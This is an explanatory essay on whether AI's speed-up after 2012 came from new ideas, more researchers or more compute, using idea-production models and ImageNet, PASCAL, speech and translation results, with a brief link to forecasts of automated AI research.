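# Why AI progress sped up after 2012: new ideas, more researchers or more compute

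## What changed in AI research around 2012?

Deep learning is machine learning that uses neural networks with many layers. The networks learn from examples by backpropagation, which computes how to change each weight in the network to reduce the network's error. Around 2012, deep learning replaced older methods in image and speech recognition, and between 2014 and 2016 it did the same in machine translation. Researchers had refined the older methods for years, and in speech recognition for decades. For most of that time, neural networks could not beat them.

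### The systems that deep learning replaced

The best-known test in computer vision was the ImageNet challenge, a yearly contest from 2010 to 2017 to classify photographs into 1,000 categories. In the first two years, a typical entry began by turning small patches from all over the photograph into lists of numbers. A common method, SIFT, records how strongly the brightness changes in each direction within a patch, which keeps the numbers fairly stable when the light or camera angle shifts. The software then condensed these lists into one long vector for the whole photograph. A support vector machine (SVM), a classifier trained to separate two classes by the widest margin, used this vector to assign the photograph to a category.

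According to the contest's history, *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), a team from NEC, Illinois and Rutgers won in 2010 with a system that combined SIFT, a texture measure and an SVM. A Xerox team came second that year and won in 2011. It used Fisher vectors, which record how a picture's patches differ from typical patches, and a separate SVM for each category. In systems like these, only the classifier learned from the labels. People designed the features, and much of the research consisted of designing better ones.

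Speech recognisers cut the sound into short frames and reduced each frame to a list of coefficients describing its spectrum. A hidden Markov model then represented the utterance as a sequence of unseen states, each standing for part of a speech sound in the context of the sounds before and after it. A large system had thousands of states. For each one, a Gaussian mixture model, which is a weighted sum of bell curves, gave the probability that the state would produce a particular frame. The recogniser searched for the sequence of states, and so of words, that best accounted for all the frames.

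In *Deep Neural Networks for Acoustic Modeling in Speech Recognition*, Hinton, Deng and colleagues (2012) say the biggest single advance in speech recognition was the algorithm that made its models trainable, which was then nearly forty years old. They also point to a weakness of models that represent data as mixtures of bell curves. Such a mixture needs a great many parameters to describe points near the surface of a sphere, whereas a suitable formula needs only a few. They argue that speech, too, has a simple underlying structure that mixtures describe inefficiently, because a small number of moving parts produces it.

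Translation systems relied on counting how often phrases matched in translated text. *Statistical Phrase-Based Translation* (Koehn, Och and Marcu, 2003) set out a design that soon dominated the field. Koehn, Och and Marcu used software to align the words in each sentence of the European Parliament's proceedings with those in its human translation. The software then used these alignments to list every matching pair of short phrases, and how often each pair occurred, in a phrase table. With phrases of up to four words, 320,000 sentence pairs gave more than three million entries. Such a table can match the German "es gibt", literally "it gives", with "there is", which word-by-word translation would miss.

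To translate a foreign sentence *f*, the system looked for the English sentence *e* with the highest value of

$$p(f \mid e)\; \times\; p_{\text{LM}}(e)\; \times\; \omega^{\text{length}(e)}$$

The first factor multiplies the phrase table's relative frequencies by a probability for each change in phrase order. The second comes from an n-gram language model, which estimates how likely each English word is given the two words before it (later systems usually used three). The last corrects the length of the output. *Unsupervised Statistical Machine Translation* (2018) explains that later versions added more scores for each phrase pair and tuned the weight of every component to raise a measure of quality. Unlike the image classifiers, these systems learned nearly everything from data, but they stored it in separate tables of short fragments, and the language model used only the previous few words.

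### Neural networks and how they learn

A neural network consists of many copies of one simple element, the unit. Unit *j* takes the outputs $y_i$ of the units in the layer below, multiplies each by a weight $w_{ij}$, adds a constant $b_j$, and squashes the total into a number between 0 and 1:

$$x_j = b_j + \sum_i y_i w_{ij}, \qquad y_j = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x_j}}$$

The outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next. In an image classifier, the bottom layer receives the pixel values and the top layer has one unit for each category. A final formula, the softmax, turns the top layer's totals into probabilities that add up to one. The layers in between are called "hidden" layers. Nobody specifies what their outputs should be, and training determines which features they compute.

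The weights start as small random numbers, so the first answers are worthless. Suppose the network gives a photograph of a cat a probability of 0.2 for "cat". The usual measure of error, the cost *C*, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability on the right answer, here about 1.6. At a probability of 0.9 it would be about 0.1. Backpropagation finds out, for every weight in the network, how much *C* would change if that weight rose slightly. It starts at the top, where the error signal $\delta_j$ of each output unit is the probability it gave minus the probability it should have given, so 0.2 − 1 = −0.8 for "cat". The signals then travel down through the same connections that carried the outputs up:

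$$\delta_i = y_i(1-y_i)\sum_j w_{ij}\,\delta_j, \qquad \frac{\partial C}{\partial w_{ij}} = y_i\,\delta_j$$

A single pass from the top layer to the bottom computes the derivative for every weight. Each weight then moves a small step in the direction that reduces the error, and the process repeats with another small batch of examples. Almost all of this is multiplication and addition on large tables of numbers, and much of it can run in parallel.

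Unlike a plain network, a convolutional network has built-in information about which pixels are neighbours. It slides one small set of weights across the whole image, so it needs to learn a detector for a feature such as a vertical edge only once and can then use it everywhere. This reduces the number of weights and makes the output less sensitive to an object's position in the image.

Recurrent networks process sequences such as speech or text. They take in one item at a time and carry a list of numbers, called the state, from each step to the next, so the result at the tenth word can depend on the first. In practice, they had trouble retaining the early items. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist in Montreal whose theoretical work had predicted this problem, describes in *Springtime for AI* (Scientific American, 2016) how later designs reduced it by storing information for longer.

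### From backpropagation to neural translation, 1986 to 2016

The basic methods of deep learning existed well before 2012. David Rumelhart and colleagues published backpropagation for networks with hidden layers in 1986 (others had found it earlier), and Yann LeCun built LeNet, a convolutional network, in 1989. Interest then faded, which Koch and Peterson (2024), in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, trace to the difficulty of training. Backpropagation gave no guarantee of finding the best weights, needed manual tuning and repeated attempts, and ran slowly on processors that did one calculation at a time. Support vector machines (SVMs), an alternative method, performed well and came with mathematical guarantees.

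In speech recognition, neural networks with a single hidden layer had some success around 1990, but they didn't improve on Gaussian mixture models by enough to replace them, and came to be used mainly to supply extra features to the older systems. Bengio recalls that by the mid-2000s it was hard to publish work on neural networks or to persuade graduate students to study them.

The revival came out of a small Canadian research programme led by Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto. In 2006 its members trained deeper networks one layer at a time. Each layer learned to model the structure of its input without labels, and its outputs then became the training data for the layer above. Backpropagation made only the final adjustments to the whole network. Layer-by-layer training gave the network a much better starting point than random weights and reduced overfitting, in which a network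 fits accidental quirks of its training examples and then does badly on new ones.

Speech recognition was the first of the three fields to change. Between 2009 and 2012, groups at Toronto, Microsoft, Google and IBM replaced Gaussian mixtures with deep networks, at first on a small test collection and then on five tasks with large vocabularies. Hinton and colleagues, writing for all four groups, report that the networks did well against highly tuned older systems on all five tasks and beat them by a large margin on some. The new systems still used the hidden Markov model, and their networks learned from state labels produced by a system of the old kind.

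In October 2012, Richard Rashid, Microsoft's top scientist, publicly demonstrated speech software during a lecture in Tianjin, China. As he spoke, a program displayed his words in English and then spoke them in Mandarin in a simulation of his voice. Markoff (2012) reported in *Scientists See Promise in Deep-Learning Programs* that the speech software made 30 per cent fewer errors than earlier models.

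That same autumn a deep network won the ImageNet challenge. No team had entered one in 2010 or 2011, and only one team did in 2012. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton built the network, AlexNet, and its error rate was about ten percentage points below the runner-up's. *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* (2019) quotes a later remark by LeCun, Bengio and Hinton that mainstream researchers had "largely forsaken" convolutional networks until that contest. Most of the entries in 2013 used convolutional networks, and in 2014 almost all did.

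For years, neural networks were add-ons to statistical translation systems, used to rescore candidate sentences, according to *Learning Phrase Representations using RNN Encoder-Decoder for Statistical Machine Translation* (2014). In 2014 researchers began to use neural networks for the whole translation. One recurrent network, the encoder, turns the source sentence into numbers, and another, the decoder, produces the translation word by word. *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate* (2014) reports that Sutskever and colleagues used such a system to come close to the best phrase-based results for English-to-French translation.

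Phrase tables were still the dominant approach to machine translation in 2015, as *On the Integration of Linguistic Features into Statistical and Neural Machine Translation* (2020) notes. A year later, Sennrich, Haddow and Birch entered neural systems in a shared test of news translation, described in *Edinburgh Neural Machine Translation Systems for WMT 16* (2016). Human judges ranked their systems first or tied for first in seven of eight translation directions, among systems restricted to the permitted training data.

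### Three explanations

Within a few years, a method from the 1980s became dominant in three fields that had little in common technically. One explanation is that the new approach opened an area where little had been tried, so the same research effort produced more improvements than before. Another is that far more people and money entered the research, which could have raised the pace even if no individual researcher became more productive. A third is that cheap parallel computing made an old method work, above all through the graphics processing unit (GPU), a chip that does many simple calculations at once.

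*A Golden Decade of Deep Learning* (Dean, 2022) illustrates the case for computing. As an undergraduate in 1990, Jeffrey Dean, later a leading engineer at Google, wrote a thesis on training neural networks in parallel. He was convinced that using 64 processors instead of one would let them tackle more interesting problems, but he later estimated that they needed about a million times the computing power of 1990. Koch and Peterson also credit computing, together with large datasets, and deny that any major intellectual advance lay behind the takeover. But the explanations are hard to separate, because a faster chip lets a researcher try more ideas in a week, and a striking result draws in more researchers, who buy more chips.

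The cause of the speed-up after 2012 matters for forecasts of what happens when AI systems do AI research, which they have begun to do. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, reports an estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, that Anthropic's benchmark scores rose in one year by as much as they would previously have risen in two, and that AI help with coding accounts for 80 per cent of the acceleration. The estimate carries substantial uncertainty. Whether AI research by AI systems keeps speeding up progress depends partly on the returns to research. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, express these as *r*, the number of times software doubles in capability when cumulative research effort doubles. In their model, with AI systems doing the research and hardware fixed, progress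 accelerates if *r* is above 1 and slows if it is below 1. Their main evidence on AI covers image recognition from 2012 to 2022 and language models from 2012 to 2023. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, also propose to measure returns from observed growth rates, and their rough calculation suggests that the feedback is strengthening but cannot yet sustain an acceleration by itself. If the field moved to a new approach in 2012, returns measured since then come from a period when easy ideas were still available, and may be too high for a mature approach. If growing compute caused most of the progress, a large number of AI systems doing research on a fixed stock of chips may achieve much less than those returns imply.

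## How could one tell new ideas from more researchers or more compute?

Economists relate the growth of a technology to the research behind it with an equation called an idea production function. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, survey the ways of fitting one to data, and start from a version by the economist Charles Jones:

$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} = \theta\, A^{-\beta}\, I^{\lambda}$$

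*A* is the level of the technology, for example how much a program achieves with a given amount of computing, so the left side is its growth rate. *I* is the research input, such as the number of researchers. The exponent λ describes how growth changes when more researchers work at the same time. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers produce twice the growth rate. If it is below 1, growth rises by less because they duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent β describes how much harder it gets to find ideas as the technology advances. If β is 1, the same researchers achieve half the growth rate once *A* has doubled. The constant θ covers everything else that makes research in the field easy or hard.

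Suppose that *A* and *I* both grow at steady rates, $g_A$ and $g_I$. The left side of the equation is then constant, so the right side must be constant too. That can only happen if the growth of $I^{\lambda}$ exactly offsets the shrinking of $A^{-\beta}$:

$$\lambda\, g_I = \beta\, g_A, \qquad r = \frac{\lambda}{\beta} = \frac{g_A}{g_I}$$

With an *r* of 2, research input that grows by 3 per cent a year sustains technological growth of 6 per cent. The threshold of 1 for self-accelerating AI research follows from the same equation. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the workforce in such research grows in proportion to *A*. The growth rate then becomes proportional to $A^{\lambda-\beta}$, which rises with *A* only if λ is larger than β, which means an *r* above 1.

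### A refilled pool of ideas

*A Stochastic Model of Applied Research* (Evenson and Kislev, 1976) gives a possible reason for β to be positive. It treats applied research as repeated draws from a fixed distribution of outcomes, with researchers keeping the best result. For the exponential distribution, which the paper uses as an illustration, the hundredth draw raises the expected best result by only a hundredth as much as the first. Basic research can make the draws productive again by shifting the distribution or opening a new one.

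They took the idea from sugarcane breeding in Barbados. A station there had selected from random crosses since 1880. It released ten important varieties between 1902 and 1912, but only one between 1914 and 1928. In 1929 it began to cross plants deliberately for the traits it wanted, while continuing the old programme. Over the next ten years the old programme needed about 13,000 seedlings for each successful variety. The new one needed 1,800 for each of its first five, and 2,700 for each of the next nine. More staff cannot explain the difference between the programmes, because the figures measure seedlings per successful variety and both programmes ran at the same station in the same years. Returns in the new programme were also falling within a decade.

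In the idea production function, *A* has two jobs. It measures how good the technology is, and it also stands for the stock of ideas that researchers have already used up. A reset separates the two. Performance stays where it was, but the used stock falls to *A*/*c*, because most of what the new approach offers is still untried. Putting *A*/*c* into the term for difficulty gives

$$\theta \left(\frac{A}{c}\right)^{-\beta} I^{\lambda} = \left(\theta\, c^{\beta}\right) A^{-\beta} I^{\lambda}$$

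Refilling the pool is therefore mathematically the same as raising θ by a factor of $c^{\beta}$ while β, λ and *r* stay the same. So with data on *A* and *I* alone, one cannot distinguish a fresh supply of ideas from anything else that makes every researcher more productive by a constant factor, such as better programming tools.

Saying that β or λ changed is a separate and stronger claim. A lower β would permanently raise the growth rate, because ideas would get harder to find more slowly from then on. After a reset, if research input keeps growing at the same steady rate, growth eventually falls back to *r* times that rate, but technology stays *c* times better than it would have been.

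### Two identical growth paths

If β and λ are both 1, θ is 0.01, the used stock of ideas is 20 and the field has 100 researchers, growth is 0.01 × 100 / 20, or 5 per cent a year. Growth would rise to the same 50 per cent a year whether a new approach cut the used stock to 2 or the field hired until it had 1,000 researchers.

The paths stay together afterwards. With β equal to 1, the stock rises by a fixed amount each year, θ*I*. After the reset it starts at 2 and rises by 1 a year, so growth after *t* years is 1/(2 + *t*). After the hiring it starts at 20 and rises by 10 a year, and 10/(20 + 10*t*) is again 1/(2 + *t*). Nobody could tell the two histories apart from a graph of performance. The difference is in the growth that each hundred researchers produce:

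| | Before | Just after | After 8 years | After 18 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth per year, both cases | 5% | 50% | 10% | 5% |
| Growth per 100 researchers, reset | 5% | 50% | 10% | 5% |
| Growth per 100 researchers, hiring | 5% | 5% | 1% | 0.5% |

The reset multiplies research productivity by ten. If λ is 1, increasing the number of researchers from a hundred to a thousand leaves productivity unchanged at first and then lowers it, because they use up ideas ten times as fast. If λ is below 1, productivity falls immediately. Hiring could be mistaken for a reset only if λ is above 1, meaning that researchers make each other more productive.

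A reset also distorts estimates of *r*. Suppose research input in the example grew by 5 per cent a year both before and after the reset. In the ten years after the reset, the technology would improve about 7.5-fold while research input grew 1.65-fold. Dividing the technology's growth rate by that of research input, which Erdil and colleagues call the naive method, would give an *r* of about 4, although the true value is still 1.

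### Who counts as a researcher

The comparison is only as reliable as the figures for research input, which are hard to get. Erdil and colleagues point out that it is often unclear whether to count input narrowly or broadly, and that in a new field the narrow count usually grows much faster because it starts so low. Suppose 1,000 people work on image recognition, and the number using neural networks rises from 100 before the change to all 1,000 afterwards. Input rose tenfold if we count only neural network researchers, which makes the field look like the hiring case, but it did not rise at all if we count everyone, which makes the same history look like a reset. The broad count is better for explaining why image recognition as a whole sped up, since people who worked on the older methods were also trying to reduce the error rate.

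Published estimates for AI often count the people who have published papers. Chan and colleagues note that too narrow a count misses work in neighbouring fields that also drives progress, which biases *r* unless those fields grow at the same rate. Economists also use the "effective number of researchers", which Clancy explains in *Are ideas getting harder to find?*, a review of the evidence. It is total research spending divided by a scientist's wage, so $80 million at $80,000 each makes 1,000 effective researchers, even if half the money went on equipment. This works well for asking whether research as a whole has become less productive, but it is less useful for separating researchers from compute, because a laboratory that spends its budget on chips appears to have hired people.

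Even with good counts, the order of events can mislead. *Research Cycles* (Bramoullé and Saint-Paul, 2006) models scientists who choose between adding to an existing field and founding a new one. Each further paper in a field is worth less than the one before, so founding a new field eventually becomes the better choice. The new field then draws in labour, and under some conditions one unit of effort spent on founding it attracts more than one unit in the next period. In this model, founding a new field leads to a rise in the number of researchers. Causation can also run the other way. In *Technological Opportunity and Growth* (Olsson, 2005), opportunities run out in the short run and changes of paradigm renew them, and a larger research workforce makes such changes more frequent in the long run. More researchers could then be the reason somebody found the new approach.

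### Adding compute

Researchers use compute for experiments, which makes it part of research input. They also use it to train the finished system, where more compute can improve performance even if nobody has a new idea.

For experiments, the simplest change to the equation is to replace *I* with a mixture of computing *K* and researchers *L*:

$$I = K^{\gamma} L^{1-\gamma}$$

Economists call this form Cobb–Douglas, and *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) uses a function of this type for deep learning. If λ is 1, growth per researcher becomes $\theta A^{-\beta}(K/L)^{\gamma}$. More computing per researcher then raises growth per researcher, just as a reset does, so anyone who counts only people will mistake one for the other. The size of the effect depends on γ. Douglas and Verstyuk (2025), in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, put γ at about 0.2 in a similar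 model, because pay makes up about four-fifths of the value added by American research organisations. At that value, a hundredfold rise in computing per researcher raises growth per researcher 2.5-fold. If γ were 0.5, the same rise would increase growth per researcher tenfold, as much as the reset in the example.

The Cobb–Douglas form also assumes that researchers and compute can replace each other to a moderate degree. Whitfill and Wu tested this in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), using yearly data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. When they measured research compute by its total amount, researchers and compute were close substitutes. When they measured it by how many experiments near the size of the largest models it could support, the two were complements, which would mean that hiring more researchers cannot speed up a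 field unless it also runs more experiments. They had only 27 observations and had to assume that every firm used a third as much compute for research as for training, so their evidence is far from conclusive.

For training, the obvious test is to run the old methods on new hardware, and the new methods with as little compute as the old ones had. Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020), in *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, did this for programs that decide whether a logical formula can be true. They ran three solvers from 1996 to 2003 and three from 2016 to 2019 on a computer from 1999 and on one from 2019, with 200 problems and a limit of 15 minutes for each. On the old computer, the old solvers solved 53 problems on average. New hardware alone raised this to 80, and new software alone raised it to 94. Fichte and colleagues conclude that software mattered at least as much as hardware.

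With both, the average was 191. The two separate gains, 27 and 41 problems, add up to less than half of the combined gain of 138, and the rest came from having new software and new hardware together. Anyone who wants to divide the credit has to choose an order. Software contributed 41 problems if it came first, and 111 if the hardware was already there. (The number of problems solved is also an uneven scale, as it depends on how many of the 200 happen to be of middling difficulty.)

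*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) summarises similar studies of linear programming, game playing and deep learning. It finds that better algorithms often improved performance as much as doubling the available compute every one to two years would have.

For neural networks, the result depends on how much compute is used in the test. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) compared two designs for language models: the LSTM, a recurrent network with a built-in memory, and the transformer, which replaced it after 2017. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a better one. At the training budgets of 2017, the paper estimated the factor at about 77. The transformer's advantage would therefore be fairly small in a test at low compute and very large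 in one at high compute, and both results would be correct. For 2012, each exchange therefore needs a stated compute level, preferably several, and a new method that does badly at the old level may still contain a real idea.

Chan and colleagues warn that existing estimates of *r* may be too high for a similar reason, since compute and software improved together.

### What each explanation predicts

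| | New ideas | More researchers | More compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Progress speeds up when a field adopts the new approach, and researchers follow | Staff or funding rises first, or at the same time | Progress follows the amount of compute, whatever the method |
| Growth per researcher | Jumps, then declines | Flat at first, then falls below its old path | Rises, unless the input figures include compute |
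| Later slowdown | As the new pool runs down | The same, unless hiring continues | When compute stops growing |
| Old methods with new compute | Stay behind | Stay behind | Make most of the gain |
| New methods with old compute | Keep much of their lead | Keep much of their lead | Lose it |

A later slowdown does little to distinguish the explanations, since the effects of the reset and the hiring in the example fade at exactly the same rate. Exchanging methods and hardware can show whether compute was enough by itself, but it cannot distinguish a reset from a larger workforce, because both leave better methods behind. Growth per researcher is needed to tell those two apart.

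Timing helps separate these explanations because the three fields changed at different dates: speech recognition from 2009, image recognition in 2012 and translation only from 2014. Researchers in all three bought similar chips and drew on the same boom in funding. If each field sped up only when it adopted deep learning, a general rise in money or computing does not explain this well by itself, though translation may have changed later because it needed more compute than the others.

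The explanations can also be true together. In Evenson and Kislev's model, nobody starts a project if a single trial costs more than its expected return, so ideas can go untried for years until trials become cheap enough. If that happened with neural networks, the exchange should give a result like the one for logic solvers, with modest gains from either change alone and a large gain from both. Growth per researcher would also jump, as in any reset, then fade as the untried ideas ran out, even if chips kept getting cheaper.

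### Measuring the speed of progress

Comparing these explanations requires a measure of how fast a field improved. For image and speech recognition, one can use the relative reduction in the error rate. A fall from 25 to 20 per cent is a relative reduction of 20 per cent, and so is a fall from 5 to 4 per cent. Over several years, the average yearly reduction comes from the ratio of the last error rate to the first. If the error rate falls from 40 to 10 per cent in four years, the average reduction is 1 − (10/40)^(1/4), or about 29 per cent a year.

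The alternative is the change in log-odds, where the odds are the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one:

$$\text{log-odds} = \ln\frac{1-e}{e}$$

Log-odds and relative error reduction nearly agree when error rates are small, but not when they are large. Halving an error rate of 4 per cent adds 0.71 to the log-odds, while halving one of 80 per cent adds 1.79. Log-odds therefore weight progress in the early years of a difficult test more heavily, which can make the period before a breakthrough look better than it does under relative error reduction.

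Each measure amounts to a choice of *A*. Relative error reduction follows the growth of 1/*e*, and the change in log-odds follows the growth of the odds. The choice can reverse the conclusion about research productivity, as Clancy shows with American maize. Between 1980 and 2008, yields rose by about 1.5 bushels per acre every year while research effort hardly changed. Research productivity therefore held steady when measured in bushels but fell by a third when measured in percentages, because annual growth slowed from 1.5 to 1.0 per cent. Erdil and colleagues recommend the scale on which exponentially growing input should eventually produce exponential growth in *A*. Percentage points of accuracy don't meet this condition, because accuracy can't exceed 100 per cent.

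Douglas and Verstyuk also point out that test scores in general have an upper limit, and that some systems already have perfect marks on the MNIST test. Near the limit, progress no longer shows in the scores. Using relative error reduction or log-odds postpones the problem, because an error rate can keep halving, but only if the test's answer key is right. If 2 per cent of the labels were wrong, even a perfect system would have a measured error rate of 2 per cent. Halving the true error rate from 8 to 4 per cent would then cut the measured rate from 10 to 6 per cent, a reduction of 40 per cent, while halving it from 1 to 0.5 per cent would cut the measured rate from 3 to 2.5 per cent, a reduction of only 17 per cent. Steady progress would look like a slowdown, which one would also expect to see if researchers were running out of new ideas.

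One remedy is to subtract the floor first. Gundlach and colleagues do this for language models, using an estimate of the prediction error that no model could remove. The estimate has to be accurate, however. If someone put the floor in the last example at 2.4 per cent instead of 2, the error above the floor would seem to fall from 0.6 to 0.1 percentage points, a reduction of 83 per cent instead of 50.

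In speech recognition, word error rate also counts words that the system added, so it can exceed 100 per cent, where log-odds are undefined. BLEU, the usual score for translation, measures overlap with human reference translations. A faultless translation in different words scores well below the maximum, and nobody knows exactly how high a score is achievable in practice. A relative error reduction calculated from BLEU would therefore mean little. It is safer to use gains in BLEU points, checked against human judgements.

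## Did image recognition improve faster after 2012?

In the ImageNet challenge, the winning error rate fell by 8.5 per cent between 2010 and 2011. From 2012 to 2017 it fell by an average of 33 per cent a year. The decline was about four times as fast in the later period, but the earlier figure comes from only two contests. Older tests give a better idea of whether image recognition was improving slowly before deep learning.

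### Progress before 2012

Caltech-101, one of the first standard tests, appeared in 2004 and covers 101 kinds of object. According to *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, researchers commonly trained on only 15 to 30 pictures of each. With 15 pictures per category, the best accuracy rose from under 20 per cent in 2004 to over 50 per cent in 2006, so the error rate fell by more than a fifth a year without deep learning. Progress was probably this fast partly because the test was new, and the first teams to try a benchmark leave many easy improvements for later teams.

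The main contest before ImageNet was the PASCAL Visual Object Classes challenge (PASCAL VOC), which ended in 2012. Its photographs came from the website Flickr, and it had 20 categories, such as car, dog and sofa. In the classification task, a system had to decide whether a photograph contained a given kind of object. In detection it also had to draw a box around each object of that kind, and in segmentation it had to assign every pixel to a category or to the background.

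Until 2008 the organisers of the Pascal challenge released entirely new photographs each year, which makes scores from different years hard to compare. From 2009 they kept the old photographs and added to them. In *The Pascal Visual Object Classes Challenge*, Everingham, Eslami and colleagues could therefore score every entry from 2009 to 2012 on the same test photographs. In classification, the best score rose over the period in all 20 categories, though not every year. In segmentation, the best accuracy rose every year, and the 2012 winner was about 4 points ahead of the 2011 winner. Detection scores also rose in most categories, but the trend was weaker.

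More data explains some of these gains. The number of photographs available for training in classification and detection grew from 7,054 in 2009 to 11,540 in 2011, and the segmentation set grew by over 30 per cent in 2012.

The idea that the field had stalled comes from object detection. Girshick, Donahue and colleagues wrote in *Rich feature hierarchies for accurate object detection and semantic segmentation* (2013) that detection performance had plateaued. They described the gains of 2010 to 2012 as small and attributed them to combining several systems and making minor changes to successful methods. They were presenting a rival method, so they had a reason to stress the weakness of the old ones.

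But the winning entries support them. The deformable part model, which matches an object's outline and movable parts against hand-designed edge features, shared first place in 2008 and 2009. The 2010 winner added more features and contextual information to the same model. The 2012 winner found candidate boxes differently but still classified them with hand-designed features and an SVM.

So detection plateaued, or nearly did, while classification and segmentation kept improving. The plateau may have had causes other than a shortage of ideas. Everingham and colleagues thought the biggest risk of such contests was that entrants could do well by slightly improving the previous year's winner, while a new method could lose before it had time to mature. Koch and Peterson likewise think reliance on benchmarks has discouraged exploration across AI research.

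### How the ImageNet challenge worked

ImageNet takes its categories from WordNet, a database that groups English words with the same meaning. ImageNet's makers searched the web for each category's names and their translations into Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian. They then paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to confirm that each picture matched its category. Several people voted on each picture, but the number varied by category. A picture of a Burmese cat might need five voters, and one of an ordinary cat far fewer. By August 2014 ImageNet had 14.2 million pictures in 21,841 categories.

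The challenge used 1,000 of these categories and about 1.2 million training pictures, while PASCAL VOC had fewer than 20,000 pictures in 2010. Each ImageNet photograph has only one label, even if it shows several things, so a system that answers "apple" for a picture of an apple and a strawberry might be marked wrong only because the label is "strawberry". The organisers therefore let each system make five guesses and counted an error, called a top-5 error, only if all five missed the label.

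In 2011 the organisers replaced 321 of the test's categories, including some, such as "New Zealand beach", that have no clear position in a picture. In 2012 they replaced another 90 with dog breeds. After that the classification data stayed the same until the last contest, as ImageNet (2017) confirmed.

### The winning error rates

| Year | Winner | Top-5 error | Relative reduction | Gain in log-odds |
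|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | NEC, Illinois and Rutgers | 28.2% | | |
| 2011 | Xerox | 25.8% | 8.5% | 0.12 |
| 2012 | AlexNet (Toronto) | 16.4% | 36% | 0.57 |
| 2013 | Clarifai | 11.7% | 29% | 0.39 |
| 2014 | GoogLeNet (Google) | 6.7% | 43% | 0.62 |
| 2015 | Microsoft | 3.6% | 46% | 0.66 |
| 2016 | Trimps-Soushen | about 3.0% | about 16% | about 0.18 |
| 2017 | Momenta and Oxford | 2.3% | about 25% | about 0.29 |

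The error rates up to 2014 come from the contest's history, and those for 2015 and 2017 come from ImageNet's official results. *Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge (ILSVRC) 2017* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2017) gives only a rounded figure for 2016, so the last two yearly reductions are approximate. Their average, 21 per cent a year, does not depend on the rounding. All the figures are for systems trained only on the pictures provided. AlexNet also had an entry trained with extra pictures, which had an error rate of 15.3 per cent.

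The runner-up in 2012, a team from Tokyo that used Fisher vectors, had an error rate of 26.2 per cent. AlexNet's improvement on the previous winner was the largest in the contest's history in percentage points, but it was smaller than the improvements of 2014 and 2015 in both relative terms and log-odds. AlexNet was therefore the first of several large steps. Even without the 2012 jump, starting from AlexNet's own score, the error rate fell by 40 per cent a year until 2015, when Microsoft won with residual networks.

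The rate of improvement before 2012 is much less certain, mainly because the categories changed and few teams entered. Eleven teams entered in 2010 but only four in 2011, and the 2010 winner was not among the four. Chance in the choice of photographs matters little, because each test used at least 100,000 of them. For example, the 99.9 per cent confidence interval for the 2012 runner-up's error rate is only 25.7 to 26.7 per cent.

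Some of the teams using older methods were also improving quickly. The Tokyo group's error rate fell from 44.6 per cent in 2010 to 36.0 and then 26.2, and Xerox cut its rate from 33.6 to 25.8 per cent in one year. But both were catching up with a leader that had started well ahead, so their progress is much better evidence of how fast a team could learn the best existing methods than of how fast those methods were improving.

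The runner-up in 2012 provides a third data point for the older methods. Their error rate fell from 28.2 per cent in 2010 to 26.2 per cent in 2012, or about 4 per cent a year. This may slightly understate their progress, because having to tell 120 breeds of dog apart probably made the 2012 test harder. Xerox, which entered again in 2012 with a French partner, did slightly worse than the year before. But if the older methods had improved by 33 per cent a year from 2010, their error rate would have been 12.7 per cent by 2012, less than half the runner-up's. The change in 90 of the 1,000 categories cannot account for a gap that large.

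The three data points show that the contest's best results improved much more slowly from 2010 to 2012 than in the years that followed, but they are too few to give a reliable long-run rate for the older methods. Those two slow years may not have been typical, since the error rate on Caltech-101 fell about as fast in the mid-2000s as ImageNet's did between 2015 and 2017.

The number of entries also grew, from 29 in 2012 to 81 in 2013 and 172 in 2016. The best of 172 attempts will usually beat the best of 29, even if the typical attempt is no better. The winning error rates therefore partly reflect more people trying, as well as larger networks that used more compute.

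### Detection after 2012

At the 2012 ImageNet workshop, researchers argued over how much AlexNet's result meant, including whether it would carry over to object detection on PASCAL VOC, where progress had been slow. Girshick and colleagues tested this with R-CNN. The system starts with about 2,000 regions of a photograph that might contain an object, and stretches or squeezes each one into a square of fixed size. A convolutional network with AlexNet's design turns each square into 4,096 numbers, which are used by SVMs, one for each category, to classify the region.

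The contest scored detection by average precision. A system ranks its boxes by confidence, and a box counts as correct if its overlap with the true box is more than half the total area the two cover. The score is high when correct boxes rank near the top and the system misses few objects. Mean average precision is the average of this score over all categories, with a maximum of 100.

| PASCAL VOC test set | Strongest older system compared | R-CNN |
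|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 34.3 | 58.5 |
| 2010 | 40.4 | 53.7 |
| 2012 | about 41 | 53.3 |

The results for 2010 and 2012 are more trustworthy than those for 2007. The 2007 labels are public, and Everingham and colleagues saw some evidence that researchers had tuned their systems to them. Girshick and colleagues used the 2007 photographs to choose their design. For the later test sets, whose labels were hidden, they submitted each of two main versions only once.

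An older system that began with the same candidate regions, but described them with hand-designed features, scored 35.1 on the 2010 test. R-CNN's lead of almost 19 points must therefore come mainly from how it described the regions. The network's design may not account for all of the lead, because R-CNN had first trained on ImageNet's 1.2 million labelled pictures and the older systems had not. Further training on PASCAL's own pictures added 8 points on the 2007 test.

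Detection also kept improving after the first jump. When Girshick and colleagues replaced AlexNet's design with a 16-layer network from 2014, the score on the 2007 test rose from 58.5 to 66.0, which reduced the gap to 100 by 18 per cent. The deeper network took about seven times as long to run.

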